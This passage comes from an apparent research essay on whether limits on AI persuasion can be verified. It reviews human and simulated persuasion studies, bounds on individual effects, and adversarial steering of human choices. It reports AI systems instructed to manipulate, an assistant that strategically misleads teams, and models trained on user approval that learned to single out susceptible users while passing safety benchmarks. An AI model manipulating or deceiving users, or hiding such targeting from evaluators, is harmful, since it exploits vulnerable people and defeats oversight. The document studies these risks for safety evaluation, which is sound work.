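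These averages apply only to the systems tested. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were apparently the same size but differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. A developer who relies on a measured average therefore has to measure it again after an update. The figures may well be too low for current systems, because the newest models in the study date from spring 2025 and larger models tended to persuade better when the researchers held post-training constant.

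The Google DeepMind study, by Akbulut and colleagues, covered more subjects and countries. It compared one-sided information cards with conversations in which Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers gave the model a goal and told it not to deceive, and in the other half they told it to use specific manipulative techniques. The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side switched to the side the cards or the model favoured.

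| Subject | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance the model did much better than the cards. In health it beat them only when instructed to manipulate, and the gap between 41 and 46 per cent could be chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model less engaging on health, and that the health cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews by other users. Either way, a developer who tested only health would have badly underestimated the effect in finance.

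Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. The Indian participants strengthened their existing views on health and policy less often, but they were more likely to ask for advice, sign a petition or give up money. They would therefore seem more or less susceptible than the others depending on whether a developer measured actions or beliefs.

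In the policy conversations, counting a system's manipulative remarks was a poor substitute for measuring its effect on people. A language model acting as a judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3 per cent of responses when the system was instructed to use them and in 8.8 per cent otherwise, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while disparaging an out-group was associated with more. These are correlations, and the system may have used fear more often when someone was already resisting.

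*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,035 people in the US and the UK who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as encouraging emotional dependence, or benign, such as encouraging rest. The researchers scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Only one score, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. So a filter that removes manipulative wording from M does not by itself put a limit on the persuasion effect.

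### People who barely move and people who move a lot

The studies that report on individuals suggest that an average shift of nine points does not mean everybody moves nine points. In Shen and colleagues' data, the average change in belief was 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, but the median was near zero and the standard deviation was about 22. The typical participant hardly moved, while some moved a long way, in both directions. Part of this spread is probably noise, since people who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers.

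In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded participants' beliefs before, during and after a conversation. Participants in the US discussed a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5, which always argued against their initial leaning. In the standard version, they rated the claim after each of GPT-5's four messages.

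The researchers sorted 84 of these belief records into two groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 44 people in the first group ended an average of 0.039 closer to GPT-5's position, and the 40 in the second ended an average of 0.437 closer. People in the second group typically moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back. The average over all 84 is about 0.23, which describes neither group well.

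These results do not establish that there are two kinds of people. The sorting method, k-means, divides any data into as many groups as the researcher asks for, so it would split people into two groups even if their belief shifts ranged continuously from small to large. Each person discussed only one claim, and someone whose belief barely changed when discussing social media might have changed more on another subject. Asking people for their belief after every message may also affect their answers. Moore and colleagues call the behavioural findings provisional.

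Even so, 40 people with an average shift of 44 points are too many for a designer to ignore. If ε is 0.05 and the guarantee covers beliefs, the designer has good reason to include people like them in H. The endpoint averages did not show how unevenly the movement was distributed.

### Simulated people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers often test persuasive systems on language models that play the listener. Moore and colleagues compared two such listeners with one of their own design. The first was a language model playing a participant, and the second also had a description of how the participant's beliefs were connected. Their own listener stores probabilities for a small network of related beliefs and updates them by a fixed rule after each message. Its language model only interprets messages and writes replies, so unlike the model in the simulated court described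 earlier, it does not have to follow an equation.

A separate language model then read transcripts and belief records and rated how human each listener seemed. Real people scored 80.0 out of 100, the network listener 81.3, and the two ordinary listeners about 64.

The ordinary listeners were also strangely susceptible to repetition. Moore and colleagues tested all three listeners against a persuader that only repeated, turn after turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. Both ordinary listeners moved further for this persuader than for GPT-5, by 0.076 and 0.098 on average. One of them changed its belief about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet from 0.03 to 0.92 after the repetition, but hardly reacted to GPT-5's arguments. The network listener moved less for the repetitive persuader than for GPT-5.

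Ordinary listeners could also be much easier to move in one direction than in the other. The listener with the description of connected beliefs moved from 0.01 to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote. When it started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued the opposite, it stayed there.

In a contest between six persuaders, the repetitive one came second against one ordinary simulated listener and first against the other, ahead of several leading models, but last against the network listener. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much less persuasive against the network listener than against the ordinary ones. A developer deciding which systems are safe to release, who wanted to find and restrict the most persuasive one, would therefore get a different answer depending on the simulator.

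The evidence that the ordinary listeners are poor substitutes for people is stronger than the evidence that the network listener is a good one. Moore and colleagues did not try the repetitive persuader on people, so its last place is plausible but untested. They checked how well each simulated listener reproduced the final beliefs of real participants with similar starting beliefs, and the average errors were nearly the same, at 0.143 for the network listener and 0.145 for both ordinary ones. None of the three is accurate enough to show that a particular kind of person does not exist.

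### What an average leaves open

Suppose that 30 per cent of people choose an option without a message, and 40 per cent of a comparable group choose it after reading the message. The average effect is 10 percentage points, but this does not show how many people the message won over, because some people may choose the option only without the message. In a population of 100, the message could have won over 10 people and put off none, or won over 20 and put off 10.

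| | Choose it either way | Won over | Driven away | Refuse either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody driven away | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| As many as possible driven away | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

In both populations 30 people choose the option without the message and 40 choose it with the message. The share won over can therefore be anything from 10 to 40 per cent, and the share driven away anything from 0 to 30 per cent. In general, if p₀ is the share who choose the option without the message and p₁ the share who choose it with the message, then:

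max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share won over ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share driven away ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

These are Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and a larger experiment does not narrow them. More participants would make the estimates of 30 and 40 per cent more precise, but nobody can both read the message and not read it, so no individual's effect can be observed. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) proves that the bounds on the share of people whom a change makes worse off are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data. In his example, half of a website's users click with the old design and half with the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker.

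*Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Fan and Park, 2010) shows how to estimate bounds on the whole distribution of effects for outcomes on a scale, such as beliefs. Suppose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 both in the control group and in the group that talked to a chatbot. The average effect is zero, but the chatbot could have moved half of the people up by 50 points and the other half down by 50.

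The DeepMind results include a case where the average could mislead about individuals. Among people whose initial view on a health supplement was neutral or already matched the side argued for, 58 per cent strengthened it considerably after reading the cards, and 50 per cent did so after talking to the model without manipulation instructions. The model was therefore less persuasive than the cards on average. But the bounds allow for up to 42 per cent of these people to have been persuaded by the model when the cards would not have persuaded them.

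The human models in H give probabilities, so a message can change a person's chance of choosing the option without making the choice certain either way. This makes the problem worse. Suppose the message raises the chance of choosing the option from 1 in 22 to 12 in 22 for 22 people, and lowers it from certainty to zero for 8 others. On average, 9 of the 30 people choose the option without the message (30 per cent) and 12 choose it with the message (40 per cent), but every person has a persuasion effect of at least 0.5.

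Alternatively, the message may have raised everyone's chance from 0.3 to 0.4, so that it affected nobody by more than 0.1. An experiment in which each person chooses once cannot distinguish the two populations. A measured average effect of 10 points is therefore compatible with a guarantee at ε = 0.1 holding for everyone or failing for everyone. Few people would think the first population likely, but their reason would be a belief about human nature that the experiment did not test.

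### Narrowing the bounds

Covariates, which are facts about people recorded before the experiment, can help. Suppose an earlier survey shows that half of the people lean against the option and half lean towards it. Suppose also that the two halves respond to the experiment as follows.

| | Choose it without the message | Choose it with the message | Won over | Driven away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning against | 5% | 10% | 5 to 10% | 0 to 5% |
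| Leaning towards | 55% | 70% | 15 to 45% | 0 to 30% |
| Everyone | 30% | 40% | 10 to 27.5% | 0 to 17.5% |

The overall results are the same as before, but the largest possible share of people persuaded has fallen from 40 to 27.5 per cent. The survey also shows which half contains most of the uncertainty.

Covariates can also reveal harm that the average effect doesn't show. Kallus analysed an experiment in France that compared job counselling by private and public providers. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average employment rate. The participants' background data narrowed the bounds on the share of people harmed only a little, but enough to show that the switch must have left some people without a job who would otherwise have found one.

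The bounds meet only if the covariates predict with certainty what each person would do in at least one of the two conditions. Predictions about persuasion are far less accurate than that. Shen and colleagues had four language models predict each participant's change in belief from the transcript and the initial belief. The predictions correlated with the real changes at between 0.38 and 0.46, so even the best accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Two of the models overestimated the change, and GPT-4o underestimated it. Adding each person's demographic details and personality scores made little difference. Statistical models fitted to such data might do better than general-purpose language models, but they would need to be far more accurate than this to make the bounds meet.

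Asking people for their view before and after a conversation shows how much each person's answer changed. This change equals the effect of the conversation if they would otherwise have given the same answer twice. A control group helps check that assumption. If its members' two answers rarely differ by more than ten points, a participant who moves by 44 points has almost certainly responded to something in the conversation.

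Choices are harder to repeat than ratings. To estimate the messages' effect on one person to within five percentage points when she is close to undecided, a researcher would need to watch her make about 800 choices with messages and 800 without. By then she would have grown tired or realized what the messages were trying to do, so the result would no longer describe how she responded at the start. People make some choices, such as how to invest their savings, only a few times in their lives. Averaging over many smaller choices gives a person's typical susceptibility, but the guarantee is about her response to the worst message.

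### The rule of three

Suppose researchers solve this problem and can recognize a strongly affected person when they see one. They test 3,000 people at random and find none. If a share p of the population were strongly affected, the probability of missing all of them would be (1 − p)^3000. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.001

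If a test of n people finds nobody who is strongly affected, the share of the population who could be is at most about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. This is the rule of three, and it holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 3,000 people tested, the limit is 0.1 per cent, or a million people in a service with a billion users. To lower it to a thousand people, the researchers would have to test three million and again find nobody. At 99.9 per cent confidence, which seems more fitting for a guarantee, the limit is about 6.9/n.

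These limits hold only in ideal conditions. If the test detects a strongly affected person only half the time, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. Large studies also divide their participants among many conditions. In the last two of Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments, 47,417 people were spread over 697 issues, about 68 per issue. Even if nobody in one of those groups were strongly affected, the limit for that issue would be about 4 per cent. Pooling the issues gives a much lower limit, but it applies only to the mixture of issues in the study, and someone who is firm on taxes may be easily swayed on vaccines.

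Dropouts are a bigger problem for claims about individuals than for claims about averages. In the same experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants left after being assigned to a condition but before giving a final answer. Hackenburg and colleagues filled in the missing answers with the participants' initial views, and their main results hardly changed. But nobody knows how strongly the conversations affected the people who left, and even 1.7 per cent is 17 times the 0.1 per cent that the rule of three allows.

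The rule of three also applies only when the count is zero. Moore and colleagues found large average shifts in 40 of 84 people, so for ordinary claims and shifts of this size, the question is how common such people are. The rule becomes relevant for extreme effects that the experiments did not try to produce, such as a person giving away her savings because a chatbot suggested it.

### People whom the studies never reach

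All of these calculations assume a random sample of users, and no persuasion study has one. Hackenburg, Moore and Shen and their colleagues all recruited through Prolific, a website where people do research studies for pay. Hackenburg and colleagues accepted only adults fluent in English who had passed a writing test. Moore and colleagues discarded conversations in which people wrote very short messages or replied very quickly. In Shen and colleagues' sample, 72 per cent of participants used AI frequently or daily. The screening is a sensible way to get good data, but these samples leave out children and many people who write poorly or are new to AI.

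Asking for consent further narrows who takes part. Moore and colleagues told participants beforehand that an AI system would try to persuade them and that the subject might be contentious. People who find such conversations upsetting could decline, and those who accepted had been warned in a way that ordinary users may not be. Shen and colleagues, with approval from an ethics board, did not reveal the hidden aims until the end, but their participants still knew they were in a study.

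A small difference in who joins a research panel can greatly weaken the rule of three. Suppose that highly susceptible people are only a tenth as likely as others to sign up. If they make up 1 per cent of users, they make up about 0.1 per cent of the panel, and a random sample of 3,000 panel members would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. Finding none in the sample would then be compatible with ten million highly susceptible people among a billion users.

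Ethics rules similarly limit the messages that researchers can test on people. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, so they used invented supplements, funds and charities and explained the deception afterwards. Shen and colleagues avoided self-harm, threats and other high-stakes subjects. The DeepMind researchers also tested the model on simulated participants, using more aggressive instructions than they could use with people. Manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5 per cent of its responses there, compared with 30.3 per cent in the human study, though the researchers attribute the difference mainly to how simulated participants behave. The harshest messages have therefore been tried only on simulated participants, whose reactions are poor evidence of how real people would react.

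The exposure is short as well. Moore and colleagues stopped every conversation after ten minutes, and Shen and colleagues' participants had a single session.

Some features of the experiments, however, could make the average effect larger in the laboratory than in everyday life. Participants are paid to have conversations that they might never have started at home, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would voluntarily sustain long political discussions with an AI system. In the DeepMind study, participants could not leave the browser window to check what the model told them. A smaller average effect in everyday life is less reassuring about individuals, because the people who choose to talk to a chatbot for hours may be the ones most open to its influence.

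Kallus notes that reweighting can correct an unrepresentative sample if the recorded covariates explain who is missing. A study with too few older people can count each of them more heavily. But reweighting can't represent a group with no members in the sample, and the study may not have recorded loneliness or a recent bereavement. The same problem arises when results from one country are applied to another. A developer with British and American data could reweight by age and education and still be wrong about India, where the DeepMind study found different responses on nearly every measure.

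A system may also pick out susceptible users and give them special attention, in which case even a representative sample would understate their importance.

### Claims the data can support

The measurements can support a bound on the average effect in a defined population. A developer could reasonably claim that a given version of a model moves British adults on a research panel by at most 13 points on average, in conversations of up to ten turns about listed political issues. A larger sample makes the claim more precise. Such a claim would be useful to an electoral authority, which cares more about how many votes change than about whose votes they are.

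With one more assumption, an average also limits the share of people who are strongly affected. Suppose that a conversation never moves anyone away from the model's position. Then the strongly affected people cannot be too numerous, because nobody's movement in the other direction offsets theirs:

share moved by at least d points ≤ average effect / d

The most persuasive combination in Hackenburg and colleagues' study moved people by an average of 15.9 points. If nobody moved in the opposite direction, at most 32 per cent of people could have moved by 50 points or more. But that assumption is doubtful, because arguments sometimes backfire. The negative correlations for fear and guilt in the DeepMind study are at least a hint of this.

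A developer can also define a visible sign of strong influence, such as a change of more than 50 points, and directly bound the share of people who show it. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen panel members do, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of the panel would in the same conversations. Like any exclusion based on rarity, this claim does not limit how strongly any one person in that 0.1 per cent could be influenced.

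## Whether the evidence holds against a persuader that searches for weaknesses

Every measured persuasion effect depends on the messages that researchers happened to try, but a guarantee has to cover the message that an optimizing system would pick because it works best. The exclusion argument's premise about messages is therefore much harder to satisfy when the persuader searches for effective messages than when it doesn't.

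### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose a system can send 1,000 messages, and a human model predicts that none of them affects a particular person's choice. The prediction is right for 999 of them, but the other message is certain to make her do the harmful thing, so the model's error for that message is 1. The model's average error over all the messages is only 0.001, and a test of 100 messages drawn at random would miss the exception nine times in ten. But a persuader that tries all 1,000 and keeps the most effective one will send her only the exception, so the model's error for the message she receives is always 1.

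A guarantee can also fail when most of the model's errors are small, because the persuader can search for the messages with the largest errors. Suppose the model predicts an effect of 0.02 for every message, and the real effects are normally distributed around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model is right on average and seldom wrong by more than two percentage points. But the most persuasive of 1,000 messages will typically have an effect of about 0.052, and the most persuasive of a million about 0.069. Both exceed 0.05, so a guarantee with ε = 0.05 fails in both cases.

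A persuader that searches using only the human model will pass over the dangerous message, because the model predicts that it is harmless. It will favor messages whose effect the model overestimates, and these will work less well on people than predicted. A persuader that learns from people's actual reactions can find the dangerous message. A search through the model therefore reveals a real weakness if it finds a message that also works on people, but finding nothing doesn't show that people are safe, since the model may lack a weakness that they have.

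### Steering people in three games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan gave the first clear demonstration on people in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (PNAS, 2020). They trained one neural network to imitate people playing a simple game and a second, the adversary, to steer the first. Then they let the adversary play against new people.

In the first game, people chose repeatedly between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice paid off. The adversary decided when each square would pay, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each, so neither square was better overall. The imitation had learned from 484 people. The 157 new players chose the adversary's target square 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from people with no preference.

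The second game tested self-control. Players saw 350 symbols and had to press a key for the common kind and hold back for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of them. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it did not see how anyone responded. After it had trained on a model that imitated 770 people, 139 new players made an average of 11.7 errors against it, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so these averages don't cover the players who found the task hardest.

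In the third game, which was about trust, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest some of it with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to pay back. The imitation was built from the play of 232 people, and the adversary played the partner. One version of the adversary was trained to earn as much as possible, and it earned significantly more from 209 new players than a partner that repaid at random. Another was trained to equalize earnings, and with 155 players the gap in earnings was smaller than with the random partner.

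The adversaries did somewhat worse against people than against the imitations. In the first game, the imitation chose the target square 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those the imitation learned from. They also discuss a more general problem, extrapolation error. An imitation learns from ordinary play, but an adversary creates situations that seldom occur there, and the imitation predicts poorly in them. Researchers could retrain the imitation on how people respond to the adversary and repeat the process. The 70 per cent therefore comes from a first attempt, and a longer search might do better.

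### Weaknesses that a theory misses

A designer might prefer to build H from an established theory of how people learn, such as Q-learning, in which a person keeps a running estimate of how rewarding each option is and updates it after every choice. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a separate adversary against simulated Q-learners, and it got them to choose the target square 73.4 per cent of the time. Against the imitation of real people, the same adversary achieved 58.1 per cent. A designer who searched for weaknesses in the Q-learning model would therefore have found an attack that shifted the imitation's choices by about 8 percentage points, when a shift of 26 points was possible.

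People can find such weaknesses without a fitted model. The game with two squares was also used in an international competition, in which 3,521 people each played against one of the submitted algorithms. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winning entry in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They wrote its rules by hand, starting from the idea that people like regular patterns. The 262 people who played against it chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time and earned no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned about three rewards more than the rest. According to Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, standard models of learning from reward cannot explain some of these results, such as players being drawn more by a pattern than by the expected payoff. A class H made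 up only of such models would leave out many of the people who played.

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), a study of teams, gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the study, 25 teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. In each round, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points that went to correct answers. The assistant was right 75 per cent of the time for ten rounds. After that, it chose when to mislead the team, using a prediction of how the students' trust would change.

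With 12 teams, the prediction came from a cognitive model in which trust depends on how often a teammate has been right or wrong. With the other 13, it came from a neural network fitted to data. The adversary using the cognitive model had no statistically significant effect on scores (p = 0.12), while the one using the neural network reduced them significantly (p < 0.01), and the difference between the two was also significant (p < 0.05). Someone who had tested the teams only with the cognitive-model adversary could have concluded that they were fairly safe.

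Twelve teams are too few to show that the first adversary was harmless, and average scores fell under both adversaries. The adversaries also had different objectives and planned a different number of rounds ahead, so the human model may not explain the whole difference in harm. A later abstract of *Learning to Lie* reports that the cognitive model predicted trust nearly as well as the network. If that is right, a modest difference in average accuracy accompanied a larger difference in harm, as one would expect when an adversary can choose where to use its predictions.

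### Which parts of behaviour change

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied what adversaries of this kind change in people's decisions. They fitted neural networks with only four internal units to people's choices. With a network that small, researchers can see where a person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening to her.

In a game with two options, the adversary changed how people responded to getting no reward. Without the adversary, people settled on a slight preference for one side after unrewarded choices of one option, but with it they settled on the other side at odds of about 3 to 1. Their responses to rewards did not change significantly (p = 0.396). In a key-pressing game like the one above, the adversary reversed the response to the rare symbol and broke up the response to the common one into several unstable patterns.

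A human model can therefore predict most of a person's reactions well while an adversary exploits the ones the model predicts poorly. A designer who tested the model only on people's reactions to rewards would have found nothing wrong with it.

People's earlier behaviour also predicted how far the adversary would move them. The correlation was −0.60, which accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in susceptibility. This is better than the language models in the previous section did from conversation transcripts, though the task here was much simpler. George and colleagues also report that 36 per cent of people resisted the adversary, and that these people had initially been nearly indifferent between the options. They propose using such measurements to identify people at risk before anyone manipulates them, but a persuader with the same records could use them to choose its targets.

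### Rare users whom the system can recognize

This undermines the argument that a designer may leave people out of H because they are rare. Rarity gives them some protection only while the system cannot tell users apart.

Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible, and a manipulative reply gains one point of approval from each of them and loses one point with everyone else. Sending it to all users changes approval by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points per user, so training the system on approval will discourage such replies. But a system that can recognize susceptible users gains approval by sending the reply only to them.

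The persuader needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that a user is susceptible before the reply is worthwhile. Since the prior odds are 2 to 98, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 49. Six independent clues are enough if each is twice as common among susceptible users as among others. A long conversation, or a memory of earlier ones, could easily contain six such clues.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of targeting in simulation. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users, also played by language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to gamble, steal or take drugs, and some approved of replies that encouraged the urge. Even when only 2 per cent of users approved of such replies, the model learned to encourage those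 users while giving appropriate advice to the rest.

In the main experiment, the chatbot could see a note on each user's character, and these notes made susceptible users sound gullible. Williams and colleagues then tried other clues, with half of the users susceptible. When the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the two groups began with identical descriptions, the chatbot had to tell them apart from the conversation alone, and it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent with others. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common susceptible users are, as the calculation above also implies.

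When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which did not contain the clues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data, even up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to prevent the behaviour but made the models look safer on the benchmarks.

Real users may be harder to sort than simulated ones, but some traits linked to susceptibility are easy to notice. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 people saw AI answers with explanations, some of which used persuasive framing to defend a wrong answer. The people most inclined to trust the wrong answers were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI highly. A chatbot can often guess these traits from the way someone writes, or ask about them.

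A developer could try to hide these clues from the system during training. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) found targeting similar to that in Williams and colleagues' study and contrasted it with training in which the user's type is hidden. In theory, a system trained this way learns to suit an average of all types, so it can no longer single out a minority but may treat everybody a little worse.

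A designer who relies on rarity therefore needs a bound for every group that the system could pick out, as well as for the whole population. This takes far more data, because a random sample of 3,000 people contains only about 60 members of a group that makes up 2 per cent of users. If none of the 60 is strongly affected, the rule of three can rule out only shares above about 5 per cent for that group. The researchers would also have to make sure that the system has the same clues in the test as in use.

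### Reasons to expect smaller effects in real life

The experiments with people used narrow tasks. Participants chose between two squares they had no reason to care about, and each reward was worth one cent. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that results from such a controlled setting may not carry over to real decisions. They cite an analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, it found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for their own algorithm.

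Part of this gap is surely due to the artificial task. But the figure for nudges is also an average over interventions that people designed in many ways, while the figure for the algorithm belongs to the winner of a competition. Some nudges could have large effects even though the average is small, so the analysis of nudges does not show what a determined search would find outside the laboratory.

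Effects on firmly held beliefs may be smaller too. None of the experiments in this section tried to change such a belief, and a person probably wouldn't give up her religion as easily as she switched squares. In the large British trial described earlier, people who disagreed with a position moved further towards it than others did, but they had more room to move, and people can disagree without being firmly convinced. Still, many harmful choices do not require anyone to abandon a conviction. A person choosing a loan or a supplement, for example, may have no strong view beforehand.

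Another reply is that searching for weaknesses in real people is slow and expensive. Dezfouli and colleagues used imitations of people because they considered training an adversary directly on people unfeasible. Training for the first game took up to 900,000 steps. If each step had required one human choice, they would have needed 9,000 people making 100 choices each. Williams and colleagues likewise say that repeated training on real users would be very costly and might be unethical.

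This argument is good for researchers and small-scale attackers but weak for a company with a hundred million users, for which 900,000 reactions are a small part of a day's traffic. If the company trains its system on users' approval, it is already running a search on real people, whether or not anyone intends to find their weaknesses. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of such training.

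Delayed feedback makes it harder for a persuader to find weaknesses. The adversary in the team study could be effective partly because everyone learned the correct answer after each round. In real life, it may take years to find out whether financial advice was good, so a persuader has less to learn from. But the students also relied on immediate feedback to notice that the assistant was unreliable. They gave it fewer points as its mistakes accumulated, although by then it had already lowered their scores. Without that feedback, they might have trusted it for longer. A persuader that wants approval or a sale also doesn't need to know the correct answer, because it finds out at once whether it succeeded.

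### When a failed search counts as evidence

The best support for leaving a human model out of H would be a serious search that found no messages that make people behave as the model describes. In the team study, Musaffar and colleagues got no significant result with their theory-based adversary, but their other adversary succeeded against teams from the same university. If they had tried only the first, they would have reported a search without a significant result. A failed search is therefore informative only if the researchers also report how hard they looked.

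The number of messages tested is not enough to show how thoroughly researchers have searched for weaknesses. Suppose they try 1,000 messages chosen at random and none has a strong effect. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 per cent of all messages could still have one. That is 3,000 in every million, and a persuader needs only one of them. Researchers therefore have to use the results from earlier messages to choose the next ones.

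The number of people who see each message matters as well. Suppose a message raises the probability of a choice from 30 to 40 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect, researchers need to show the message to about 170 people, even with a very large control group. With 50 people per message, they would detect it only about a third of the time. Testing 1,000 messages with 170 people each would take about 170,000 people, more than twice as many as took part in the British trial. A smaller search can still be useful if researchers drop weak messages early and concentrate on promising ones, but they should state how large an effect they could have missed.

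Researchers can test a search method by planting weaknesses in simulated listeners, such as an unusual response to one phrase or a weakness that only people who like red have, and counting how many the method finds. If it finds only 5 of 20, its failure to find any in real people is weak evidence that they have none. Finding 19 would make that evidence stronger, but only for weaknesses similar to the planted ones.

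It would also help to report how the largest effect found grew with search effort. In the earlier bell-curve example, the largest effect rose from about 0.052 after 1,000 messages to 0.069 after a million. Researchers who stopped after ten messages would typically have found an effect of about 0.035 and could have wrongly concluded that ε = 0.05 was safe. If the largest effect stays well below ε while researchers increase their effort a hundredfold, the case for exclusion is much stronger.

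Such a result is more credible when it comes from competing teams, because they are unlikely to overlook all the same weaknesses. In the game with two squares, a neural network and a hand-written rule both got people to choose the target about 70 per cent of the time. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound because several of their design choices were arbitrary, though the similar scores may mean that much larger effects are hard to achieve in this game. If several independent teams had instead tried hard and none had exceeded 52 per cent, a designer would have a reasonable case for leaving easily steered players out of H, at least for that game.

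Researchers also have to search for weaknesses about as hard as the deployed system could. Studying 10,000 conversations teaches them little about a system that has a million every day and learns from each one. A developer can narrow this gap by not training the system on users' reactions and by preventing it from adapting to them in other ways. The system could still have picked up effective methods from its original training data, but it could no longer improve on them by experimenting on users, so the researchers' search would be a fairer test of what it can do.

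## Can the boundary of the class be tested?

Suppose researchers want to know whether people are perfect Bayesians or neglect correlation completely. They recruit a million people for the courtroom example and show each of them one report. Both models predict the same answers. A report with a likelihood ratio of 7/3 moves either kind of person from a belief of 0.3 to one of 0.5, and the models also agree about every other single report. The experiment therefore gives no evidence for either model over the other, however many people take part. But with ten linked reports, the models imply very different ceilings on convictions, 0.60 for the Bayesian and 0.94 for the person who neglects correlation.

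Two messages are enough to separate the models. If the researchers show the same report twice, the Bayesian stays at 0.5, while the other person multiplies her odds by 7/3 again and ends at 0.7. If individual answers vary around these figures with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average answer of ten people will be closer to the correct figure than to the other one about 94 per cent of the time, provided all ten are of the same type.

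An experiment can test a boundary only if the models on its two sides predict different results in that experiment. A guarantee depends only on how people respond to the messages in M, the set the system can send, so two human models that predict the same responses to all of those messages give the same bound, and the designer need not choose between them. For example, correlation neglect, the error of treating linked reports as independent, does no extra harm if the system can send each user only one report. If the system can send linked reports, researchers can send them too and test for the error. For every boundary that affects the bound, some message in M would in principle reveal the difference. The hard part is finding that message, showing it to the right people and agreeing on what the result means.

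### How much a class rules out

A class that allows nearly everything has no boundary worth testing. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, propose a way to measure this, which they call restrictiveness. They generate random, invented data sets, find the version of the theory that fits each one best, and compare its error with that of a naive rule:

restrictiveness = average over invented data sets of (error of the theory's best version / error of the naive rule)

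A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that fits random data no better than the naive rule scores 1. The choice models with unrestricted noise that Haile and colleagues studied would score 0.

Suppose people start from even odds and state their belief in a claim twice, once after a weak message supporting it and once after a strong one. The naive rule predicts 0.5 both times. Under the theory, the strong message never leaves people with a lower belief than the weak one. If someone answers 0.8 after the weak message and 0.4 after the strong one, the closest pair the theory allows is 0.6 and 0.6, with a squared error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The naive rule's squared error is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10, so the ratio of the theory's error to the naive rule's is 0.8. If all pairs of answers are equally likely, half of them satisfy the theory and have a ratio of 0. The other half have an average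 ratio of 0.5, so the theory's restrictiveness, which is the average ratio over all pairs, is 0.25.

The economist Reinhard Selten had earlier proposed measuring the share of conceivable behaviour that a theory fits exactly, which is one half in this example. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out a weakness in his measure. An arbitrary theory could divide all possible pairs of answers into a grid and allow only cells covering half of the total area. By Selten's measure, it would rule out as much as the theory in the example. But if the allowed cells are small and evenly spread, like the black squares of a chessboard, every forbidden pair is very close to an allowed one, so the theory's restrictiveness, which depends on distance, is near 0. Measuring distance suits persuasion better, because excluding a dangerous person achieves little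 if H still contains somebody almost identical to her.

### How much a class explains

A restrictive theory can still be wrong. Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a second score, completeness, in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019):

completeness = (naive rule's error − theory's error) / (naive rule's error − lowest possible error)

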